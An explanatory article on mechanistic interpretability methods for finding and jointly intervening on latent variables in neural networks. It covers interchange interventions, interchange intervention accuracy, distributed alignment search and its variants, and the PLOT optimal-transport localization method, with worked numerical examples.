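# Finding and jointly changing several interacting variables inside neural networks

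## What it means for a network to contain a variable

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those numbers in terms a person can follow. For example, one group of numbers might represent the carry in an addition, and another the position of the right answer in a list. Such quantities are called *latent variables*. Researchers guess that a network represents a particular variable, look for the numbers that encode it, and test the guess by replacing those numbers and observing the output. Most tasks involve several latent variables, and the effect of one on the answer may depend on the values of the others, so a full test has to change several in the same run.

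### Activations and sites

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes on a new list. Researchers call such a list an activation vector, and often call a single entry in it a neuron. Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. A transformer layer adds its result to that vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between token positions. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. BERT-base, a 2018 model used in many early experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its vectors are 768 numbers long.

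A *site* is any place in a network where an experimenter can change the activations. It may be a layer, a token position, an attention head, a neuron or a *subspace*. A subspace is a set of directions along which the experimenter can change an activation vector without changing its components in the perpendicular directions.

### Causal models

To say what a site stands for, we need a description of the task to compare the network with. A *causal model* is such a description, written as a small program whose named variables follow from one another by fixed rules, so we can work out what would happen if we set one by hand. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a causal model of two-digit addition. The model's inputs are the ones digit and the tens digit of each number. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to at least 10, and 0 otherwise.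 The last digit of the answer is the sum of the ones digits, minus 10 if there is a carry, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

Setting a variable by hand is called an *intervention*. It replaces the rule for that variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. Interventions are hard to do cleanly in most sciences but easy in a neural network, because the experimenter can read and overwrite every number exactly.

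### Reading a quantity and changing it

The easiest way to look for a carry is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the carry from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the carry, but they may play no part in producing the answer.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but replacing that unit's value with any other number would not change the network's output.

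They found a similar gap in a BERT model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences were full of quantifiers and negations, and BERT got 88% of the test examples right. Probes recovered the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every site the researchers tried. But replacing activations had the predicted effect at only a few sites, the best of which was in the fourth layer. At most sites, then, the information was present but did not have the hypothesized causal effect.

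By 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had altered the activations of a language model to study how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. In 2020, two lines of work replaced activations with values the same network had produced on a second input. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from medical statistics that separates a drug's direct effect on a patient from its effect through intermediate steps, such as a headache that leads the patient to take aspirin. They treated the neurons and attention heads of the language model GPT-2 as the intermediate steps. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the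 neuron to the value it takes when the sentence has "man". Some components amplified one another's effects, an early sign that changing components one at a time can miss interactions between them.

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, but it does not by itself establish which quantity the component represents. To establish that, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts introduced the interchange intervention in the same year. The 2021 paper connected it to an existing mathematical theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, May 2025) brings both approaches under one set of definitions, in which mediation analysis is the special case where the causal model has a single variable between input and output.

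### One swap in full

An *interchange intervention*, or swap, uses two inputs. The *base input* is the one the network is processing, and the *source input* supplies the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues give an example with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source.

The experimenter first works out the result in the causal model from its rules. On the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. On the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. The experimenter then reruns the base with the carry held at 0. The last digit is still 2, because it depends only on the ones digits. The tens digits and the carry give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the causal model outputs 32.

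Suppose we hypothesize that two directions of the residual stream, at the token for the second number, hold the carry. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on 30 + 47 and records the activations along those directions. The experimenter then runs the network on 17 + 25, overwrites the same directions with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the network outputs 32, its output matches the causal model's for this swap.

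The number 32 is the right answer to neither sum, so the change must have had an effect, and that effect was not simply to copy the source's answer. Replacing the whole vector for the second number before the first layer would not produce 32 either, because the network would in effect receive 17 + 47 and should answer 64. Getting 32 requires a site where the replacement transfers the carry and leaves the digits unchanged. It is not yet known whether real language models have such a site. In two models from 2024, Mueller and colleagues found at best faint signs of one.

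### Alignment and agreement

The pairing of the carry with those two directions is an *alignment*. A complete alignment gives each variable in the causal model its own site, with no overlap between sites, and sets aside the parts of the network that the causal model leaves out. It also needs a translation from activations to values, since a site holds real numbers and a carry is 0 or 1. The inputs determine this translation. For example, the site's activations on 30 + 47 translate to "carry 0" because that sum has a carry of 0. If the site had the same activations on another input whose carry is 1, no consistent translation would exist and the alignment would be wrong.

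One successful swap is weak evidence, so experimenters run many and count. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

IIA = (swaps on which network and causal model agree) ÷ (all swaps tried)

Ordinary task accuracy is the special case of IIA where the source and base inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing. A network can therefore perform its task perfectly and still have a low IIA, as the Stanford AI Lab stresses in an introduction to the method.

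Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. To two decimals, its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Now align h₁ with the first input and h₂ with the second, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping the first variable makes both inputs true in the causal model, so the prediction is "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the network answers "false". It does keep the two inputs apart, but along directions tilted 20 degrees away from its neurons, which is why later methods learn a rotation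 before they swap.

The choice of swaps also affects the score. For two random additions, the carry is the same about half the time, in which case the causal model predicts no change. A site with no influence would agree with the causal model on those swaps and score about 0.5. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues based their success rates on swaps that changed the output label.

### The definition of causal abstraction

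IIA is a graded version of an exact relation. A causal model is a *constructive causal abstraction* of a network when two procedures always give the same result. One is to make a change inside the network, let it run, and translate the outcome into the causal model's terms. The other is to translate the input and the change at the start, and let the causal model run. Write run(M, x, i) for the values of all the variables in a system M on input x under intervention i. Let N be the network, C the causal model and τ the translation. The condition is then

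τ(run(N, x, i)) = run(C, τ(x), τ(i)), for every input x and every intervention i

The interventions are those that the alignment can translate, which in practice means setting each site to a state that some real input produces there. The equation compares all the variables of the causal model, whereas IIA compares only the final output.

The definition is demanding because the equation must hold for every intervention, and an intervention may set one variable or several. The equation therefore also covers every *joint swap*, an interchange intervention on two or more variables or sites in the same run, often with a different source for each. An alignment that holds when each variable changes alone meets only part of the definition.

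### Variables that interact

The hierarchical equality task, from the psychology of reasoning, shows how much considering variables jointly can matter. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is true when both pairs match or neither does, so it is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but false for (A, B, C, C). The natural causal model has two latent variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does, and it outputs "true" when the two variables are equal.

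Take (A, A, B, B) as the base, and draw replacement values from sources in which the relevant pair does not match:

| Variables swapped | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | true |
| Left only | no | yes | false |
| Right only | yes | no | false |
| Both | no | no | true |

Flipping either relation flips the answer, and flipping both restores it. Two variables *interact* when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Here, flipping the left relation changes the answer from "true" to "false" if the right pair matches, and from "false" to "true" if it does not.

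Many variables do not interact. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction uses a network that adds three numbers, with a causal model that adds the first two and stores the third separately. If the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's partial sum of 4 with the source's 9 raises the output from 9 to 14. Replacing the third number raises it from 9 to 10. Replacing both raises it to 15, an increase of 6, which is the sum of the separate increases of 5 and 1. In this causal model, the results of the single swaps therefore determine the result of the joint swap. In hierarchical equality, by contrast, two changes that each reverse the answer have no net effect when made together. The *interaction effect* is a way to measure this departure from additivity.

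The joint swap in the last row of the table counts as evidence only alongside the two single swaps that should give "false". The network answered "true" before any swap, so jointly swapping two sites that have no influence on the answer would also produce "true".

Correct answers alone would not show that a network uses these two relations. Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that two other causal models also solve the task perfectly. One has a variable for the left relation only and leaves the rest to the final step, while the other's only latent variable is the identity of the first object. Swaps can separate these hypotheses because each predicts different results when a variable changes.

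Most of the swaps the definition covers are joint swaps. In the theory paper, Geiger and colleagues worked through a version of the task with three possible shapes, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one relation requires a base and a source, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations for each relation. A joint swap with two sources has 81³ = 531,441. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that the abstraction holds exactly, and checked it with code. In a large trained network, an experimenter can test only a sample of the swaps, and a sample of single swaps tests none of the joint ones.

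### Parallel and serial variables

The two equality relations are *parallel* because neither depends on the other and both are used to compute the same result. Variables are *serial* when one is used to compute the other. For example, Mueller and colleagues' causal model of multiple-choice questions first works out the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter printed there.

Suppose the base labels its options A, B, C and D and the fourth is correct, while the source labels its options W, X, Y and Z and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the network answer B, the base's second letter. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer X. Swapping in both should also give X, because the letter is then set directly and no longer depends on the position.

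With serial variables, changing the later one should completely hide a change to the earlier one. A joint swap can check this by taking the position from one source and the letter from another. If the answer still changes with the position while the letter stays fixed, the site aligned with the position affects the output through a route missing from the causal model. One task can contain both parallel and serial variables. In two-digit addition, the carry is parallel to the tens digits, which it combines with, and serial with the leading part of the answer, which it helps compute.

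## Learning a separate subspace for each variable

Swapping neurons works only if each variable has its own neurons, and ordinary training doesn't make a network separate its variables this way. In the 1980s Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others described distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron is part of several patterns. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for such patterns by learning a subspace for each variable in the causal model, using swaps as training examples.

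### Two variables spread over two neurons

The AND network from the previous section shows why a rotation helps. Its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the causal model predicts "true", but swapping the first neuron gives −0.26, or "false".

To see what went wrong, write the pair of neurons as one vector:

(h₁, h₂) = x₁(0.94, 0.34) + x₂(−0.34, 0.94)

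The first input moves this vector along a direction 20 degrees away from the first neuron's axis. The second input moves it along the perpendicular direction. So we measure the vector along those two directions instead:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂  
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the same as their inputs. Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's turns the base into (1, 1). Converting back to neurons gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which is "true", as predicted.

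The neurons are the wrong sites, but this would be easy to miss, because swapping the first neuron gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 choices of base and source, all except the one above. Swapping y₁ succeeds in all 16, but so does swapping along any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees, because the output only has to fall on the correct side of zero. A perfect score therefore only narrows the direction to that range.

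Here we can get the angle directly from the weights, but in a large network with non-linear steps between layers, nobody knows the right directions in advance.

### How the search works

DAS finds the directions by trial and correction:

1. The experimenter writes a causal model, picks a layer and token position to examine, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. The experimenter generates training swaps. Each consists of a base input, the variables to change, and a source input for each of them. The causal model supplies the answer that the network should give.
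3. The network runs on the base and on every source, and the program records the activation vector from each run.
4. The program multiplies each vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which describes the same vector in rotated coordinates. One block of coordinates belongs to the first variable, another to the second, and so on. A leftover block belongs to none of them.
5. In the base's rotated vector, the program overwrites the block of each chosen variable with the same block from that variable's source. It then rotates the result back and lets the remaining layers run.
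6. The program compares the output with the causal model's answer and adjusts R by gradient descent, so that this answer becomes more probable. It then repeats the process with new swaps.

Steps 4 and 5 fit into one formula. Write h(x) for the activation vector on input x, b for the base, and s₁ to sₖ for the sources of the k variables. Let Pⱼ be the operation that keeps the coordinates in variable j's block and sets all others to zero, and let P₀ do the same for the leftover block. The swap replaces h(b) with

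h\* = R⁻¹[P₀R h(b) + P₁R h(s₁) + … + PₖR h(sₖ)]

The first term preserves whatever the base's vector contains besides the k variables. Each later term adds the value of one variable, taken from that variable's source. R⁻¹ converts the sum back to the network's coordinates. To leave a variable unchanged, we use the base as its source.

In the AND network, suppose the base is (0, 0), the source for the first variable is (1, 0) and the source for the second is (0, 1). The two variables use up both dimensions, so there is no leftover block. The formula takes y₁ = 1 from the first source and y₂ = 1 from the second, and the output is again 0.08, or "true". The right answer to all three inputs is "false", and swapping either variable alone also gives "false".

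The loss measures how far the network is from the causal model's answers:

L(R) = −Σ log p(answer that the causal model predicts, given h\*)

The sum runs over the training swaps, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted answer. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01.

The network's own weights stay frozen during this training. Updating them too would teach the network to follow the causal model, as Geiger and colleagues deliberately did in earlier work, instead of testing whether it already does. The matrix R must also remain orthogonal after every update, so it can turn the vector but not stretch or shrink it.

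### Fitting one subspace at a time

A swap depends only on the subspaces, not on which axes R uses inside each of them. *What is DAS doing?* (sfeucht) illustrates this with a base vector (a, b, c, d) and a source vector (e, f, g, h). If the variable occupies the second and third positions, the result is (a, f, g, d). Rotating, swapping and rotating back gives the same result as removing the base's component in the subspace and adding the source's.

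An experimenter looking for only one variable can therefore skip the full rotation. Mueller and colleagues learn only the k perpendicular directions that span the variable's subspace, which takes much less computation. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a full rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, while eight directions have 32,768.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this version on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024. They asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and fitted separate subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. If the base asks for two months after April and the source asks for six months after October, replacing the base's starting month with the source's should give December, two months after October.

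They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512. At layer 18, just before the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately), eight dimensions were enough to reach an IIA of 93.4% for the starting month and 97.5% for the number to add. Immediately after that block, IIA for the resulting month was 85.2%. In plain addition, IIA for the two inputs was only 61.7% and 63.8%, even with 16 and 15 dimensions.

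Fitting each variable's subspace separately does not ensure that the subspaces are perpendicular. If the subspaces for the starting month and the number to add overlapped, a joint swap from two sources would have to write two different values into the same directions. Fitting a single rotation to all the variables prevents such overlap.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) sets up DAS in this joint form to test whether language models represent differences in number and differences in unit. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also states the formula with several sources, but each swap takes replacement values from only one.

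### Two equality relations in a small network

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons, giving it each object as a random vector of four numbers. It answered every test example correctly, including those with objects it had never seen. They then froze the network and trained rotations on 640,000 swaps for each causal model.

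The table gives the IIA in the first layer for two causal models, one with a variable for each relation and one with a variable for the left relation only. Chance is about 0.5, and each score is the best of three runs.

| Dimensions per variable | Both relations | Left relation only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When each relation gets eight dimensions, the two together fill the 16-dimensional layer, so a joint swap from two sources replaces the base's entire vector. The score already reaches 0.97 with two dimensions each, when the swap leaves 12 of the base's 16 dimensions unchanged. The joint alignment never exceeded 0.57 in the second layer and was at chance in the third. By then the network had probably combined the two relations into a single answer.

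Aligning the variables with neurons worked much worse. The researchers tried groups of adjacent neurons in what they call a brute-force search, and the best joint alignment scored 0.60. They also took the learned rotation and assigned each of its directions to the neuron it most resembled. This scored 0.73, so the search had missed a better alignment.

Testing every possible group of neurons is impractical. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million possible groups of 16, and the researchers estimated that testing them all would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

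In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger sets a network's weights by hand so that it represents the two relations in separate neurons. Four neurons hold the difference between the first two objects, and four others hold the difference between the last two. Replacing the activations of either group with those from another input, or of both groups with those from two different inputs, gives the predicted answer in all 2,048 cases tried. The trained network computes the same function, but its relations are spread across its neurons.

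### Negation and entailment in BERT

The second experiment used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one of them. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

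The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The two variables interact in the same way as the equality relations.

BERT got every example right. The researchers looked for both variables in the vector at the first token, a marker that BERT uses to make its final classification.

| Layer | Dimensions per variable | Negation and entailment | Entailment only |
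|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 64 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 256 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The best alignment with individual neurons derived from a learned rotation scored 0.51 for the two variables, which is about chance.

### Why a joint score can be higher or lower

In the small network, aligning two variables gave a higher score than aligning one, while in BERT it gave a lower score or the same one. When a causal model had two variables, Geiger and colleagues chose at random between swapping both variables, each from its own source, and swapping just one. The score for aligning two variables is therefore an average over both kinds of swap, which they did not report separately.

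In the small network, the left relation's lower score reflects a failure of the search. The joint alignment scored 1.00 on a mixture that included swaps of the left relation alone, so its eight-dimensional subspace for that relation must work almost perfectly by itself. The search for the left relation alone could have found this subspace too, but it stopped at 0.90. Training on both relations may have helped gradient descent find it, since swaps of the right relation give extra information about which directions to keep out of the left relation's subspace.

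In other cases a joint alignment is harder to find, because one rotation has to satisfy more requirements. A joint swap can fail if either variable fails to transfer. Suppose that each equality relation transferred correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both would transfer correctly 81% of the time, and both would fail 1% of the time, in which case the two errors cancel. Joint swaps would therefore give the right answer 82% of the time.

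The second variable may also be missing from the site. This could explain the score of 0.65 at layer 7 of BERT, where information about negation may not have reached the vector yet. If entailment swaps succeeded 88% of the time and every swap involving negation was at chance, an equal mixture of the three kinds of swap would score 0.63. But the researchers did not fit negation alone, so interference between the two variables could also explain the score.

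All these scores were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotations. That matters little for the 16-neuron network, where a rotation has 120 degrees of freedom and had to fit 640,000 swaps. In BERT, a rotation has almost 295,000 degrees of freedom and the joint alignment had only 24,000 training swaps, so it had much more room to overfit. Geiger and colleagues also found that DAS could raise the score in a network with random weights if its hidden layer was large enough.

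### Testing whether a variable is made of smaller parts

A subspace can pass every swap test for a variable without storing that variable as a single quantity. Suppose one part of BERT's entailment subspace represents the first word and another part represents the second. Replacing the whole subspace copies in both words from the source input. Later layers could then compute the entailment relation from those words, and the swap would still produce the predicted answer.

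To check for this, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside the subspace they had found. They used the second rotation to look for a subspace half the size that represented one of the variable's inputs. In the 16-neuron network, they searched the left relation's subspace for the identity of the first object, and the IIA was 0.50 or 0.51. We would expect this if the network stores whether the two objects match but not which objects they are.

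At layer 9 of BERT, the same test, applied to the identity of a word, gave between 0.97 and 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the supposed entailment variable was a "data structure" containing two word identities. On this reading, the causal model predicted every swap correctly but was wrong about what the network had computed by layer 9.

A subspace containing only a yes-or-no entailment value might also produce the BERT result. To avoid unrelated pairs such as "car" and "tree", the researchers chose a new word more general or more specific than the base's first word. They then seem to have built the source from that first word and the new one. If so, the source already has the entailment relation that the base should have after the swap, so copying that value would be enough to pass the test. Sources with a different first word would show whether the subspace contains more than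 this value.

This kind of ambiguity is less of a problem when the inputs affect the output in more than one way. In two-digit addition, for example, swapping a site that holds both ones digits would transfer the source's carry. But it could also change the last digit of the answer, which should stay the same when only the carry is swapped, and this mismatch would lower the score.

### Learning the size of each subspace

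In standard DAS, the experimenter must set the size of every subspace before training (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025). For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every possible size for one variable would take 1,024 training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the sizes along with the rotation.

The method lines up the rotated coordinates and places movable boundaries between the blocks. If variable j occupies the coordinates from boundary bⱼ to boundary bⱼ₊₁, the share of coordinate i that comes from its source is

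mⱼ(i) = σ((i − bⱼ)/β) × σ((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how gradual the rise is. With boundaries at 10 and 20 and β = 1, coordinate 15 takes about 99% of its value from the source, coordinate 10 takes half, and coordinate 5 takes less than 1%.

Because the shares change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually reduces β, which sharpens the boundaries. In the final evaluation, each coordinate comes entirely from the base or one source, as in ordinary DAS.

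Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. They told the model to say "yes" only if an item's price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. The natural causal model has two variables, whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and its output is their logical AND.

Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The best IIA was 0.90 for a causal model with only the lower-limit variable and 0.86 for the one with variables for both limits. Two other causal models, one using the midpoint of the range and the other treating the range as a single variable, reached 0.70 and 0.72. Where the method found an aligned variable, the variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions. Elsewhere the boundaries closed, leaving no dimensions.

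The researchers remarked that aligning several variables at once seemed harder, since it slightly lowered the scores at several positions. Their two-variable score does not test the full multi-source formula, because each swap used a single source. They also made the two subspaces equal in size, so the method could not show whether one variable needed a larger subspace than the other.

Several checks suggest that the alignment was not just an artifact of the search. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the two-variable score at one of the best sites from 0.83 to 0.53. The researchers also learned an alignment for the lower limit with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars. It scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a different range, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars.

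Boundless DAS can also fail to find a plausible variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model at different stages of training. The problems in each pair differed in the carry into one column, and swapping that carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

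These scores are low, even allowing for the fact that chance is far below 50% here because the model has to generate a complete number. The models could still have a carry, but spread it over several token positions or represent it in a non-linear way that no rotation would isolate.

### What perpendicular subspaces assume

DAS gives each variable a subspace perpendicular to all the others. This makes joint swaps easy to define, because overwriting one variable leaves the coordinates of the others unchanged. A network can store two independent variables along directions that are not perpendicular, so the variables' independence does not imply that their subspaces must be perpendicular, contrary to what Laird (2024) says in *Distributed Alignment Search*.

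Suppose that a network stores two variables p and q, each 0 or 1, as the vector

p(1, 0) + q(0.6, 0.8)

The base has p = 0 and q = 1, and its vector is (0.6, 0.8). The source has p = 1 and q = 0, and its vector is (1, 0). We want to change the base's p to 1 and leave its q at 1, which would give (1.6, 0.8).

If we swap along p's own direction, (1, 0), we get (1, 0.8). In the network's code this means q = 1 but p = 0.4, because the base's first coordinate already contained part of q. If we instead swap along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to q's direction and so measures p without interference from q, we get (1.24, 0.32), which means p = 1 but q = 0.4. An orthogonal swap measures and changes the vector along the same direction, but here measuring p correctly and changing only p require different directions.

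How much this matters depends on how precisely the later layers respond to the values. Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in practice. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites findings that the directions that best detect a concept in a model are nearly perpendicular to those that best change the model's behaviour.

One remedy is to replace the rotation with a general invertible matrix, so that a swap can measure along one direction and write along another. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in some recurrent networks trained to count, scores were low with a rotation but above 95% with a general invertible matrix.

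## Searching many locations for several variables

DAS learns which directions to swap, but a researcher must first choose where in the network to look. Without a good guess, they have to fit a new rotation for every combination of variable, layer, token position and subspace size. In the multiple-choice task, the two variables are the position of the correct option and the letter printed there. Gemma-2-2B, a language model from 2024, has 26 layers, so trying ten subspace sizes per layer for both variables takes 2 × 26 × 10 = 520 fits, even if the search covers only the last token of the prompt. This search took about eight and a half hours in *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026). Covering 50 token positions would take 26,000 fits.

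Fitting the two variables together is harder still, because each choice for one can be combined with every choice for the other. Trying every pair of layers with every pair of sizes would take 67,600 fits (26 × 26 × 10 × 10). Boundless DAS learns the sizes, but that still leaves 676 pairs of layers to try.

PLOT, short for progressive localization via optimal transport, narrows the search before DAS starts, or does without DAS altogether.

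### Matching variables to sites by their effects

PLOT looks for variables in a causal model and sites in a network that change the answer in the same way when swapped on the same inputs. Variables and sites are very different things, but they can be compared this way because swapping either one changes the answer to the same task.

It starts by recording these effects. For each pair of base and source inputs, it swaps each variable in the causal model and records the change in the answer. A change from B to X counts as −1 for B and +1 for X. It then swaps each candidate site in the network and records the change in the output probabilities, such as −0.8 for B and +0.7 for X. The changes over many pairs make up the *effect signature* of each variable or site.

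The next step matches the two sets of signatures by *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Each variable has an equal share of weight to distribute among the sites. The cost of sending a unit of weight to a site is the squared distance between the variable's signature and the site's.

Suppose there are two variables, A and B, and three sites, and we record only how much the answer changes on two pairs of inputs. Swapping A changes the answer on the first pair but not the second, so its signature is (1, 0). B has the signature (0, 1). The costs are then:

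| | Site 1: (0.9, 0.1) | Site 2: (0.2, 0.8) | Site 3: (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable A: (1, 0) | 0.02 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Variable B: (0, 1) | 1.62 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Ordinary optimal transport requires every site to receive the same weight. Each variable sends out 1/2, so each of the three sites must receive 1/3. The optimal plan sends 1/3 from A to site 1, 1/3 from B to site 2, and the remaining 1/6 from each variable to site 3. Site 3 therefore receives a third of the weight even though it has no effect on the answer.

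*Unbalanced* optimal transport replaces the requirement with a penalty. If site j receives weight rⱼ and there are n sites, the penalty is

β Σ rⱼ log(n rⱼ)

In the example, A can now send all its weight to site 1 and B all of its to site 2, leaving site 3 unmatched. This lowers the transport cost from 0.37 to 0.05 and adds a penalty of 0.41β. With β = 0.1, the total is 0.09, much less than the original 0.37.

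The difference was large in Gemma-2-2B, where two variables had to share 26 layers. For the position of the correct option, ordinary optimal transport chose layer 6 in all five runs, and swapping that layer never gave the predicted answer. The unbalanced version chose layer 17 or 19, where swaps succeeded 69–78% of the time.

### From a match to a change

The matching produces weights, but the experimenter still has to decide what to change. On a fresh set of input pairs, PLOT chooses how many of the highest-weighted sites to use and how strongly to change them. It rescales the chosen weights wⱼ to add up to 1. If the sites are all in one layer, it then replaces the base's activation vector h(b) with

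h\* = h(b) + λ Σ wⱼ [sⱼ(source) − sⱼ(base)]

Here sⱼ is the part of the vector that lies in site j, and λ is the strength. Chang and colleagues call this recipe a *handle*. With one site and λ = 1, a handle is an ordinary swap. With two equally weighted sites, λ = 1 moves each site only halfway to its source value, λ = 2 moves it all the way, and a higher λ overshoots. The multiple-choice search used at most five sites but tried strengths up to 30, so some candidate handles pushed activations far beyond their source values.

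PLOT can also work in stages. It first treats each layer as one site, tests the layers that receive the most weight, and keeps the best one for each variable. It then divides that layer into smaller sites and matches again. The smaller sites may be blocks of neurons or groups of *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The experimenter can also stop after the first stage and run DAS in the chosen layer.

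### Three tests of the search

Chang and colleagues first tried PLOT on hierarchical equality, in a network like the one Geiger and colleagues had used. PLOT matched the two equality relations to the network's 48 individual neurons in 4 seconds, with an average IIA of 0.993. DAS took 184 seconds and averaged 0.997.

This is surprising, since the best alignment with neurons in the original DAS experiments scored only 0.73. But PLOT had more freedom, because it could choose neurons from several layers and amplify the changes. Its test was also easier, since each handle had to change only one relation at a time, while the earlier score included joint swaps.

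The second test used a recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers. The network reads one column at a time, starting from the right, and stores information in a state of 16 numbers. The researchers looked for the first three carries. Two-stage PLOT scored 0.792 with blocks of neurons and 0.936 with principal components. When PLOT chose only the time step and DAS learned the subspace, the score was 0.991. Full DAS scored the same but took 3.6 times as long.

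In one run, the neuron handles for the three carries used 8, 16 and 8 neurons, while the principal-component handles used only 1, 2 and 1 components. The whole state has only 16 neurons, and the network also uses it to produce that column's digit of the answer. Replacing the whole state can therefore change a digit that should stay the same, which may explain why the neuron handles did worse.

The third test was the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average IIA over five runs.

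| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage PLOT, neurons | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| Two-stage PLOT, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| Full DAS | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

PLOT-guided DAS needed 20 fits instead of 520 and ran about 20 times faster than full DAS, but its average accuracy was 2 points lower. The best gradient-free handles in the table came within 3.5 points of full DAS on average, but they were 16 points worse for the position and 9 points better for the letter.

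Optimal transport may not be essential. Chang and colleagues also tried weighting each site by how often swapping it gave the predicted answer. With neurons, this scored 0.853 in 24 minutes, compared with 0.833 in 49 minutes for default PLOT. Optimal transport did slightly better, at 0.862, with a different kind of effect signature. Much of the time saved probably comes from choosing a layer before searching inside it.

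### Joint matching, separate tests

PLOT matches all the variables at once but tests them one at a time. It calibrates each handle separately, and its main score is an average over the variables. PLOT does not apply the handles for two variables in the same run in any of its three tests. A single handle can change several layers, but all those changes are for one variable.

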